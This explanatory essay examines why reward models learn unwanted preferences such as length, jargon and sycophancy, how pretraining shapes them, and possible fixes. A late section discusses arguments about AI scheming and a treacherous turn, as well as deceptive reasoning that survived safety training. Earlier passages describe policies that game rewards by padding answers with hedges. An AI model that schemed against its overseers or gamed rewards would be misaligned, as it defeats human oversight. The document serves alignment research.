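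Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 on average with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the data.

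A high rate of preference for one version doesn't by itself show amplification, though, because the rate depends only on which version scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Suppose a reward model learned that structure wins exactly 65.5% of the time and that nothing else matters. The score gap would be log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, and the model would score the structured version higher in 100% of pairs that differ only in structure. Even the 54.4% win rate for jargon, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.18, would lead a model to score the version with jargon higher in every pair that differs only in jargon.

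The length result is harder to explain this way, because in the rewritten pairs the models preferred the longer version while people mostly chose the shorter one. The correlation between length and the raters' choices was about the same in the training sample as in those pairs, so the training sample had no obvious imbalance in favour of length for the models to amplify.

The models could still have learned to reward length from the data. In the formula of Moya and colleagues, a feature's weight depends on its correlation with quality as well as with the labels. Suppose the better answer wins 80% of the time but is the longer one in only 40% of pairs, and longer answers win half their comparisons. Length then doesn't predict the winner, but the best linear reward still gives it 20% as much weight as quality, because longer answers are usually worse and would win less than half the time if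 only quality mattered.

Another possibility is that length means something different in the two sets of pairs. In ordinary data, a longer answer often contains more information, whereas the rewrites were meant to be longer but otherwise unchanged. A person can tell that the extra words add nothing, but a reward model that relies on word count can't distinguish them from useful ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) makes the related point that a mere spurious correlation doesn't explain length bias well, and that it helps to separate how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains. Raters do sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the link between length and score, but also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured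 the longer answer.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and added the feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, along with some ordinary pairs for structure and jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | How often the models preferred more of it | Disagreement with people |
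|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. With 100 pairs per feature, only the reductions for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which makes sense because the models hadn't favoured these features more than people did. In the new pairs the feature appears only in rejected answers, so the models learn to penalise it in general, not to judge when it is appropriate.

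### Different scores for equally good answers

A reward model can rank good answers above bad ones and still score equally good answers very differently. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave a score of −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion. Both answers are correct, but under the Bradley–Terry model the gap of 18 means that a judge would prefer Djokovic about 66 million times as often as Farah. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah.

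Viswanathan and colleagues measured how common this is on a set of questions with several correct answers. They counted two scores as equal if the difference between them was no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that question.

| Reward model | Good answer scored above bad answer | Equally good answers scored as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
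| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

The models do group equivalent answers to some extent, since scores spread evenly at random over the whole range would count as equal only 19% of the time. But ordinary comparisons always have a winner, and the Bradley–Terry loss pushes scores to be equal only when the data contain ties or contradictory choices. Without these, the order of equivalent answers depends on whatever else the model has learned.

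A language model trained on such scores can exploit the differences. Viswanathan and colleagues built a preference dataset in which 80% of comparisons rewarded following instructions correctly. In the other 20%, the two answers were equally correct and the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly", won. A language model trained against the resulting reward model improved at the task and then got worse, while filling its answers with hedges. Performance also fell when only 10% of comparisons rewarded hedging. Giving similar scores the same value reduced the problem.

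The logistic loss is one explanation for why such a small share matters. The weight on hedging can become disproportionately large relative to its share of the data, as with the chatbot's rare harmful requests, even in a network with no preference for simple rules.

### Simple networks or simple data

A bias towards low-degree rules would lead a reward model to use single features such as length everywhere and to memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues found this pattern in PRISM, and Shah and colleagues found it in networks trained on artificial data. But most of the findings have other possible explanations.

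| Finding | Does a low-degree bias predict it? | Could the data or the loss explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Length and compliance guide predictions on unseen pairs | Yes | Yes, if raters favour them on average |
| The model memorises exceptions | Yes | Yes, if training continues long enough |
| The model favours certain writers | Not clearly, since style combines many cues | Yes, raters favoured them too |
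| The model memorises strong preferences | No | Partly, through the loss and disagreement among raters |
| Models prefer padded answers and people don't | Yes | Yes, if longer answers in the data usually contain more information |
| Equally good answers get different scores | No | Yes, if the data contain no ties |

The data-only explanation doesn't depend on having few comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the reward that a model with unlimited capacity would learn from unlimited data. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with a user's false belief, this reward also favours agreement.

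Simple rules also predict real preferences quite well. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find 32 features in each of seven datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, only about four features were active in any one comparison. A logistic regression on these features, which is a degree-1 rule because it only adds up their effects, achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In a related test, giving the predictor the prompt as well as the answers didn't improve its predictions. The researchers suspect that the answers often reveal what the prompt asked for. The result suggests that a reward model loses little accuracy on this data if it ignores products of prompt and answer features, such as x₁x₂.

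The same analysis shows why PRISM and Community Alignment led to different reward models. PRISM's answers came from 21 writers and often differed in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Declining to take a position on a controversial topic lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 14 percentage points. Community Alignment's answers differed mainly in content, and much less in style or refusal. Refusal was almost never the only difference that could matter, so a reward model could learn little about refusing from this data. Length had a consistent effect only in PRISM, even though it was equally simple to compute in both datasets, so a simplicity bias alone can't explain that difference.

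One preference in Community Alignment closely matches the choice between x₁ and x₁x₂. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Most raters were politically centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues think they probably penalised sustainability because it was irrelevant to the questions. If so, the intended rule is "penalise sustainability where it is irrelevant", but the simpler rule "penalise sustainability" fits nearly as well. Nobody has reported which rule a reward model learns from this data. Testing this would require questions to which sustainability is relevant.

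### Separating the explanations

Changing the labels while keeping the network the same can help separate the effect of raters' choices from that of the network's bias. Movva and colleagues did this with data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning there by 31 points, and raters often chose unsafe answers over appropriate refusals. A reward model trained on these choices scored 8.9% on the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels of 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tasks. This suggests that the raters' choices had caused much of the failure.

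However, the higher score doesn't show that the model learned the intended rule. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly in the same part of the benchmark. A model could do well there by recognising apologies, without judging whether a request is harmful.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the reverse experiment, keeping the data the same and changing the network. They took two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, and trained them to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They identified ten surface features that correlated with the labels, used a language model to edit each feature out of examples without changing the correct label, and measured how the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the features and RoBERTa on six. Both had the same training examples, so an imbalance in the data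 can't explain the difference. It may come from pretraining, which the next section covers.

Neither model relied on the tenth feature, which was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when it was present. A low-degree bias might explain this, because the feature combines two conditions, though BERT did rely on how many words the two sentences shared, which also requires looking at both.

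For reward models, a cleaner test would give a simple rule and a more complex one equal support in the data. Suppose half of all prompts ask for detail. On these, the longer answer wins 80% of the time, and on the rest it wins 50% of the time. Let L be +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one, and let D be +1 if the prompt asks for detail and −1 if it doesn't. The reward that fits these frequencies best is

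0.35 · L + 0.35 · L · D.

It gives the longer answer an advantage of log 4, or about 1.4, when the prompt asks for detail, and no advantage otherwise. If the data alone determine what the reward model learns, length should not affect its scores when the prompt doesn't ask for detail.

A network with a low-degree bias learns L faster than L · D. Early in training, its preference for length on prompts that don't ask for detail, as a share of its preference on prompts that do, is

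(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

This fraction, like the chatbot's margin on harmful requests, is about half for the three-bit exponential network and 98% with 100 features. It is 7% with three features and a weight variance of 4. Experimenters could therefore keep the comparisons fixed, change the network, and check whether the unwanted preference changes by the predicted amount.

Changing the size of the dataset is another way to test where an unwanted preference for length comes from. In this example, if the low-degree bias causes it, the preference should shrink with more comparisons and enough training, because the network should then learn both terms. If the raters themselves favoured length on prompts that don't ask for detail, more of their comparisons would only make the model learn that preference more precisely.

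## How pretraining decides which preferences are easy to learn

The degree of a rule depends on which features describe the inputs. In the chatbot example, adding the feature z = x₁x₂ (responding appropriately) lowered the degree of the intended rule from 2 to 1. If z replaces x₁, the description still contains the same information, because x₁ = z·x₂, but the rule of complying with everything now has degree 2.

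Changing how the inputs are described also changes what a network learns. When the three-bit exponential network was trained only on benign requests, it scored complying with a harmful request at 0.51 and refusing at −0.51. If its inputs are z, x₂ and x₃ instead, the two rules swap eigenvalues, and the same network trained on the same answers scores refusing at 0.51 and complying at −0.51.

Any rule that equals +1 on exactly half of the inputs has degree 1 for some choice of features, because we can relabel the inputs so that the first feature is the rule's value. Even the product of 100 features, which is about the hardest rule for a network to learn from those features, has degree 1 after such a relabelling. So we can't predict anything from the claim that networks favour low-degree rules until we specify which features the network starts with.

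A reward model starts with the features of its base model, the pretrained language model that developers build it from. Pretraining therefore strongly influences which description of the preferences the reward model learns.

### When the base model has both features

The base model may represent both x₁ and z. The two rules then have the same degree, and the scale of each feature decides between them. Suppose the internal representation contains a·x₁ and b·z, where a and b are the scales, and only the output layer learns, starting from zero. If all the requests are benign, each training step changes the two output weights in proportion to a and b. The score multiplies each weight by its feature, which brings in the scale a second time, so the learned reward is proportional to

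a²·x₁ + b²·z.

On a harmful request x₁ and z have opposite signs. The score for complying, as a share of its score on a benign request, is therefore

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

If the two features have equal scales, complying with a harmful request scores 0, which is the tie between compliance and refusal found earlier. If the compliance feature is twice as large as z, complying keeps 60% of its score. If z is twice as large as the compliance feature, complying gets −60% and the reward model favours refusal. More comparisons on benign requests don't change these percentages.

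Copying a feature has the same effect as increasing its scale. Four equal copies of x₁ in different parts of the representation quadruple its term in the reward, just as doubling the scale a would. Hermann and colleagues therefore count both as "amplification". Their second factor, "nesting", is the number of nonlinear layers that a network would have to undo to recover the feature. They also describe earlier work in which image networks, given two equally predictive features, usually favoured the one that a linear layer could read out more easily before training.

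### Measuring extractability

Nobody can list all of a language model's features and their scales, but researchers can measure how easily a particular feature can be read out. They do this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from the model's internal representation. The probe's accuracy alone is a poor measure because it can be similar for real linguistic properties and for random labels (Voita and Titov, 2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*).

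One proposal is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. For 1,000 yes/no labels, a feature that the probe learns after 100 examples takes little more than 100 bits in total, while one that it never learns takes about 1,000. This total is the description length, and a shorter one means the feature is more extractable.

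Extractability plays a role similar to that of an eigenvalue, since both indicate how little data a feature needs.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this measure predicts which feature a model uses after fine-tuning. Each experiment had a target feature, which always matched the label, and a spurious feature, which usually did. Most training examples had both features or neither. The researchers replaced between 0% and 50% of the examples with ones that had only the spurious feature and a negative label. At 0%, the two features always agreed, so the training data did not favor either one.

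Relative extractability is the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract.

A small network without pretraining showed the expected pattern on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the network learned the target once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was 0.001, and the network failed to learn it even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious feature.

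The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence began with a particular kind of word, such as "often". They tested 20 such pairs of features, with 2,000 initial training examples for each. For each pair, they found the smallest tested share of contradicting examples at which the model's test score exceeded 0.99. The table gives the rank correlations of relative extractability with this share and with the average test score. The second correlation comes from Lovering and colleagues' later summary.

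| Model | Correlation with evidence needed | Correlation with average test score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

The easier the target was to extract, the less evidence the pretrained models needed. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the models used it even if the two agreed on every training example, as x₁ and z do for a reward model that has seen only benign requests. When the spurious feature was much easier to extract, the models could fail to use the target, although BERT and T5 learned every target well when trained on it alone.

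These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. They let the whole network train when they measured description length, so they measured how quickly the network learns each feature alone. That speed predicted which feature the network uses when both are available, but it doesn't explain why pretraining made one feature easier to learn than the other.

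*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) comes closer to a causal test because its experiments changed the pretraining data. They varied how often pretraining used a token relevant to the later task, and how strongly a spurious feature correlated with the label during fine-tuning. The paper concludes that models are likely to exploit information that pretraining has already made extractable. It also found that the old abilities survived fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the original task and reduced it on the new one.

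### Extractability in reinforcement learning

The language model trained on the reward model's scores can also learn to rely on either the target feature or the spurious one. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, adapted the design of Lovering and colleagues to this stage of RLHF. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. A fixed sentiment classifier rewarded positive text if the prompt had the target feature and negative text otherwise. The spurious feature was also in the prompt.

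The table shows four of the six tasks. The last column gives the share of training prompts that had to contain only the spurious feature before GPT-2 earned high rewards on such prompts in the test.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
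| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0% |

The top and bottom rows use the same two features with their roles reversed. GPT-2 needed no contradicting examples when the dash was the target feature but a great many when it was the spurious one. The results were similar for a larger GPT-2 and for a version of the task about toxic text.

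The results were less clear for prompts that had the target feature but not the spurious one, a combination missing from the training data. On most tasks with a hard-to-extract target, GPT-2 didn't learn to use the target on these prompts, even with strong evidence against the spurious feature. In the task about counting spaces, it may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues left out runs that failed to earn high rewards on prompts with neither feature.

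The sentiment classifier was fixed and its rewards were correct, so these errors arose in the language model. A chatbot could therefore learn the wrong rule even from a reward model that had learned x₁x₂ perfectly, if the chatbot's training prompts didn't separate x₁x₂ from a more extractable rule. The experiment doesn't test what a reward model learns from comparisons.

### Llama, Gemma and the greatest thing ever

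*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models built on different base models, six on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. Each reward model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

The question arose from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In that study, a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

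The new study measured such differences with word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. The researchers gave each reward model 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed, so they can't be explained by each group giving higher scores to certain words whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

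These preferences are also relative, since both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

A second set of word lists, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On positive questions, the Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. On negative questions, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect the words themselves more than values.

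### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to agency and communion nouns as answers. The two models differed in the same way as the reward models, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so the difference existed before instruction tuning.

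They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right. The log of the ratio of their probabilities is the reward that would turn one into the other, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. It has the same form as DPO's score. Used directly, this ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever say, so the researchers weighted it by the word's average probability:

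score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". Comparing the copy with the original, the score put all ten words at the top.

In the comparison between Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

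### How many comparisons narrow the gap

The ten public reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings for both. They used two separate sources of preference data. One was the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 comparisons. The other was Unified Feedback, from which they drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons.

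In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps. The Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families" and "marriages", and the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice". The rankings then settled, and some of the gap remained at the end of training.

The amount of data affected the final gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, but its source made little difference. The models came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and many datasets, including PRISM, are smaller than that.

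Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons isn't a general threshold. Reward models based on Qwen2.5-3B preferred communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. In the Skywork run, their gap to the other models hadn't narrowed after 106,000 comparisons and may have widened.

In the other result, Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after other researchers had trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this term may also have preserved the base model's preferences, but they didn't train matching models without it to check.

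The evidence is also limited because the controlled runs used small models and adjusted them through low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Full fine-tuning might move a reward model further from its base. The plots of the gap during training use only one question with one-word answers, although the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several words.

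Even so, the degree of a rule can't explain these results. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are all Transformers, and rewarding "Freedom" isn't obviously simpler than rewarding "Love". Preference datasets mostly compare full answers to ordinary requests and probably contain little evidence about which of these words is better, so the base model determines which one the reward model prefers.

How the preference gets from the base model into the reward model is unknown. One possibility is that a base model's representation makes it easy to read out the probability the model assigned to an answer. If likely answers win more comparisons than unlikely ones, a reward model could learn to score them higher, and would then inherit its base model's word preferences. An analysis in *RewardBench 2* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked text from their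 own base model or its relatives slightly higher than the other reward models did, even when the researchers separated the models by training data.

### Does spectral bias favour honest systems?

If networks favour simple rules, perhaps they also favour honest behaviour over deception, or the reverse. The best-known dispute about this concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument for expecting schemers. In this argument, many goals would give a system a strategic reason to behave well in training, and far fewer would lead it to value good behaviour for its own sake, so training should, other things equal, produce a schemer.

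Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. They consider a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples get most of the 100 million possible sums wrong, yet trained networks do generalise.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs, so limits on what they can represent don't explain why they generalize. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new inputs. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on other data, and they often had weights close to those of networks that generalize well. Ordinary training avoids such solutions even though there are many of them.

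Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For a die, one could count the six faces or the continuous range of orientations. Treating every orientation as equally likely would predict that the die often comes to rest on a corner, which almost never happens.

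They then argue that what is known about inductive bias counts against scheming. A schemer has to behave well until subtle cues show that it could succeed, and then behave very differently. This sudden switch, called a treacherous turn, would require a high-frequency function, which spectral bias disfavours. The argument takes only a few lines and is one of several they give. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

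The experiments on missing inputs support this argument up to a point. Let e be +1 in ordinary situations and −1 when a real opportunity to seize power arises, and suppose training contains only ordinary situations. Good behaviour everywhere is a constant function, which has degree 0, while good behaviour only when e = +1 has degree at least 1. Both fit the training data, and the constant is the minimum-degree interpolator. It has degree 0 however the inputs are encoded, so it would still have the lowest degree if they were recoded.

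But the same bias makes the chatbot comply with harmful requests after training on benign ones. It makes any behaviour less likely if that behaviour depends on a condition missing from training, even when developers want the system to respect that condition.

### Counting algorithms instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied in the comments under the post that one should count algorithms, not functions. If a computer reads an endless string of random bits, it runs a given n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, because only the first n bits have to match. Memorising a long list of sums takes many more bits than the rule of addition, so by this count we should expect networks to generalise. Belrose and Pope's comparison therefore doesn't apply to this way of counting.

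Hubinger's case for deception uses the same count. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the goal that the developers intended. Suppose also that it takes 15 bits to specify that the system has some long-term goal, and 10 more to say which. Any particular long-term goal then has probability 2⁻²⁵, which is 32 times lower than that of the intended goal. But there are 1,024 such goals, and if all of them lead the system to behave well in training, their total probability is 2⁻¹⁵, which is 32 times higher. (The numbers are only for illustration. Hubinger gives the argument in symbols.)

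On this view, networks' tendency to learn compact solutions rather than memorise is a reason to expect deception, because a single long-term goal is a compact way to produce good behaviour on many tasks. Hubinger adds that counting over a network's actual weights would be better, but thinks nobody understands them well enough to do this.

Belrose objected that there is no reason to expect conclusions about random programs to carry over to neural networks, and that the work on spectral bias at least concerns real architectures. Another commenter noted that Hubinger's calculation allows for many deceptive goals but only one harmless one. Many imperfect goals might also earn high reward without leading to deception, and the calculation would need to include them too.

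Hubinger also pointed to an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained large models to reason deceptively, and the deceptive reasoning survived later safety training. This shows that a network can keep such a switch once it has one but, as a critic in the same discussion replied, it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the switch.

Carlsmith accepted that good evidence about inductive biases would outweigh any counting argument, but questioned whether the evidence makes schemers less likely. A schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, and changes only its outward behaviour.

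### What recoding does to both arguments

Carlsmith changes how the outputs are described, which is like replacing x₁ with z. A reliable assistant computes a constant whether its outputs are described as good or bad behaviour or by the goal they serve, while a schemer computes a constant only under the second description. A real language model outputs text, not either of these descriptions, and the text has to vary with the prompt in both cases. Spectral bias would disfavour the schemer only if the switch in behaviour were a complicated function of the network's own features, and nobody has shown that it is.

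The description-length argument has the same weakness, because the number of bits a goal requires depends on the programming language, just as the degree of a rule depends on the features. Hubinger acknowledges that one has to choose a language that resembles what real networks learn easily. If pretraining has given the system a compact representation of what its developers intend, specifying the intended goal might take 10 bits instead of 20. The intended goal would then be 32 times as likely as all the deceptive ones together.

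The most directly applicable objection comes from a commenter on AISafety.info's *What are inductive biases*, an introductory article that repeats Belrose and Pope's argument. The commenter argues that frequency is a low-level property, and that it isn't clear how to tell whether a high-level concept built from many low-frequency parts is itself low-frequency. The commenter finds claims that maximising a goal has a short description about equally vague.

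A reward model could learn to prefer honest answers or flattering ones. Suppose a user asks a yes/no question. Let y be +1 if the answer says yes, f be +1 if the truth is yes, and u be +1 if the user believes yes, with each −1 otherwise. An honest answer has y·f = +1, and a flattering one has y·u = +1. Both rules have degree 2, so a bias towards low degree favours neither. If users were right in every training comparison, the data wouldn't favour either rule, and extractability would determine which one the reward model learned. The user's belief is often stated in the prompt, which may make it easier to extract than the truth. But if the base model already has a feature for whether a statement is true, honesty has degree 1.

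Experiments could test this version of the dispute. Researchers could measure how extractable two features, truth and agreement with the user, are in several base models, train reward models on comparisons in which the two always coincide, and test the reward models on questions where the user is wrong. A similar measurement for a treacherous turn would need examples of real opportunities to seize power, labelled separately from tests that only look like them, and developers have no such examples.

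## Attempts to change which preference is learned

Methods for fixing an unwanted preference can also test where it comes from. If the network's bias towards low-degree rules causes the preference, weakening that bias should change the preference even when the data stay the same. If the preference persists only because the comparisons don't rule it out, adding the right comparisons should remove it.

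### A penalty on Walsh weights

Learned activation functions weaken the bias by changing the network. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, change the loss instead. They add a penalty proportional to

sum over all terms of |weight of the term|.

A kernel method in effect adds a penalty of (weight)²/μₖ for each term, which penalizes high-degree terms heavily. The new penalty is the same for a weight on a single feature as for an equal weight on a product of five features, and it favours a few large weights over many small ones.

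Computing the penalty exactly requires the network's output on all 2ⁿ inputs at every training step, which is infeasible beyond about 20 features. Gorji and colleagues therefore draw a small random set of inputs at each step, chosen so that it has its own Walsh expansion. Many terms are equal to each other on such a set, and the penalty applies to the sum of the weights in each group of equal terms. With three features, for example, the set might be the four inputs where x₂ = +1. On these, x₁ and x₁x₂ are equal, so the penalty depends only on the sum of their weights, but the next step's random set will probably separate them. Large weights with opposite signs can cancel within a sum, but if the function has 25 terms and each set has 1,024 inputs, a given term shares its sum with another in only about 2% of steps.

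In one experiment, the target had ten features and five equally weighted terms, one of each degree from 1 to 5. An ordinary five-layer network trained on 200 examples learned the low-degree terms but not the high-degree ones. It also gave weight to low-degree terms that weren't in the target. With the penalty, the network also learned high-degree terms and made fewer such mistakes. Networks with the penalty also predicted better than ordinary ones on targets with up to 100 features, and at nearly all dataset sizes in three protein datasets and one about tuning graphics processors. In one of the protein datasets, pairs of features accounted for 76% of the squared weight of the 100 largest terms, and single features for 14%.

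Gorji and colleagues didn't test the method on rewards or comparisons. It wouldn't be enough in the chatbot example with only benign requests, because the penalty favours neither rule. The mixture (1 − α)·x₁ + α·x₁x₂ has a penalty of (1 − α) + α = 1 for every α between 0 and 1. The penalty can help a network use evidence for a high-degree rule, but the data in this example contain none.

### Removing a direction from the representation

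*One Bias After Another* describes a repair for reward models that developers have already trained. To remove length bias, the researchers collected a concise and a long-winded correct answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems. They recorded the reward model's internal representation h at the last token of each answer, then subtracted the average for concise answers from the average for long ones. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p. For any new answer, they replace h with

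h − (p·h)p

before the final layer computes the score. If that layer is linear with weights w, the score falls by (w·p)(p·h), which is exactly what the answer's position along p had contributed.

The table shows how often five reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the long correct answers 477, and the incorrect answers 184.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Long, before | Long, after |
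|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, rewarded length and otherwise did no better than chance. The four newer models penalised length, probably because their developers had selected training data to counter the older bias. Removing the direction shrank the gap between concise and long answers in all five, though the change was not statistically significant for Skywork-Llama-8B. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers. After an adjustment for length, four of the five modified models made better picks than their unmodified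 versions, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks won only 46% of the time.

The same procedure failed for sycophancy. In these tests the user suggested an answer, and p was the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with it. Averaged over four datasets, the procedure barely reduced how often AllenAI-Llama-8B endorsed a wrong suggestion when it would otherwise have chosen correctly, from 52% to 50%, but it greatly reduced how often the model accepted a right suggestion when it would otherwise have been wrong, from 82% to 28%. Skywork-Qwen-8B's endorsement of wrong suggestions fell further, from 26% to 18%, but its acceptance of right ones also fell, from 44% to 26%.

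A further test helps explain the difference. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate long from concise answers using AllenAI-Llama-8B's representations. It ranked a random long answer above a random concise one 99.6% of the time. After they removed one direction from the representations, a new classifier scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing. For sycophancy, the classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, and it scored between 49% and 77% even before any removal. Agreement is harmful only when the user is wrong, so removing the direction for agreement also removes helpful agreement.

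These results show that length affected the scores through something close to a single linear feature, but not why the reward models had learned to use it.

### Separating causal from non-causal factors

To remove a direction, developers have to know which bias they are looking for. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to avoid this requirement. It learns to split the representation into two parts. The score depends only on the "causal" part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second network is trained to predict the preferred answer from the "non-causal" part, while the splitting network is trained to make it fail. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which discourages the model from discarding information.

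Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.3% on dialogue like the training data and from 59.7% to 62.3% on other dialogue datasets. A harder test added "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, but equally often before both in the test data. Compared with training on data without the phrase, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

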